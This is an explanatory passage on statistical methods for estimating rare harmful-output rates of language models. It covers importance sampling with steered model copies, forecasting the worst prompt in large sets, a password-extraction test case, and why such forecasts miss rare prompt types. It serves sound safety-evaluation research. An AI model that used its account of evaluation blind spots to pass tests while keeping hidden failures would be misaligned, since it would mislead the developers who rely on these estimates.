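A popular assistant may answer millions of prompts a day, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers can happen many times a day. To show by ordinary testing that the failure rate is no higher than this, evaluators would need about 300,000 independent cases without a failure. Several methods try to estimate such rates from much smaller tests.

Some rare failures come from randomness in a model's answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

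| Model | One answer, greedy decoding | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on a single answer but differ by ten points after repeated sampling. Two versions of a repaired model could differ in the same way.

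Since 10,000 answers per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the real model, q(x) is its probability under the steered copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

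(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose the steered copy gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 2,000 times as probable under the copy as under the real model. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples from the real model would probably contain no failures. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

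To evaluate a repair this way, developers would need access to the weights, a reliable judge, and a steered copy of each version. Each copy must also fail in the same ways as the model it represents. If steering rarely produces a type of failure that the repaired model still has, a few hundred samples may not include it, and the estimate will then be too low.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to the same request worded differently. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get around safety training, the probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude. In Phi-4, the probability for one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19%.

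Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this variation between prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each prompt in a small test produces the unwanted behavior, then use the riskiest prompts to forecast the worst one in a much larger set. The forecast extrapolates a pattern in the highest probabilities. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

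Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, using the ten highest scores. With 900 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their misuse tests, 34% of forecasts for the worst prompt were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer.

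The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small sample can miss a rare type of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break down the resulting error:

forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + a remainder.

T comes from predicting a maximum from a few top scores, and it usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. C comes from curvature in what should be a straight line. G is zero unless the test set lacks a high-risk type of prompt that appears in use. In that case, every point on the line comes from ordinary prompts while the worst real failure comes from the missing type, so even a perfect fit to the ten points would not reveal the problem.

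Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimized to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total. Evaluators who drew 44 prompts independently would miss this type about 87% of the time, but with 891 prompts they would miss it only about 6% of the time. In a test on real user prompts labelled toxic, the forecasts were too low for all 11 models. Jones and colleagues generated the misuse prompts for each substance by giving one model a single instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real ones. This may explain why their forecasts were less often too low.

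Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its failures become more accurate. On the password task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But when they trained without a constraint on risk, the model became more predictable by becoming less safe, with the error falling from 2.9 to 0.33 and the highest probability of a leak rising from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They trained only models of up to 8 billion weights and tested only the kinds of prompt used in training.

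| Method | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The chance of failure on a given prompt | Failures that the steered copy rarely produces |
| Jones and colleagues | The worst prompt in a larger set | Types of prompt missing from the test |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The same, after training the model to be easier to forecast | Types missing from both the training and the test |

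Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk on "unseen" requests, but they split the rewritten requests at random. Rewordings of the same request could therefore fall on both sides of the split, so the result is weak evidence about new types of request.

If developers already know about a rare family, they can test it directly. Suppose that 0.2% of the invented assistant's conversations involve uploaded documents with false claims. A random sample of 500 conversations would include no such documents about 37% of the time. Evaluators could instead test the assistant on 300 of these documents and multiply the failure rate by 0.002 to estimate their contribution to overall failures. At the 27% failure rate from the original example, these documents would cause about 54 failures per 100,000 conversations.
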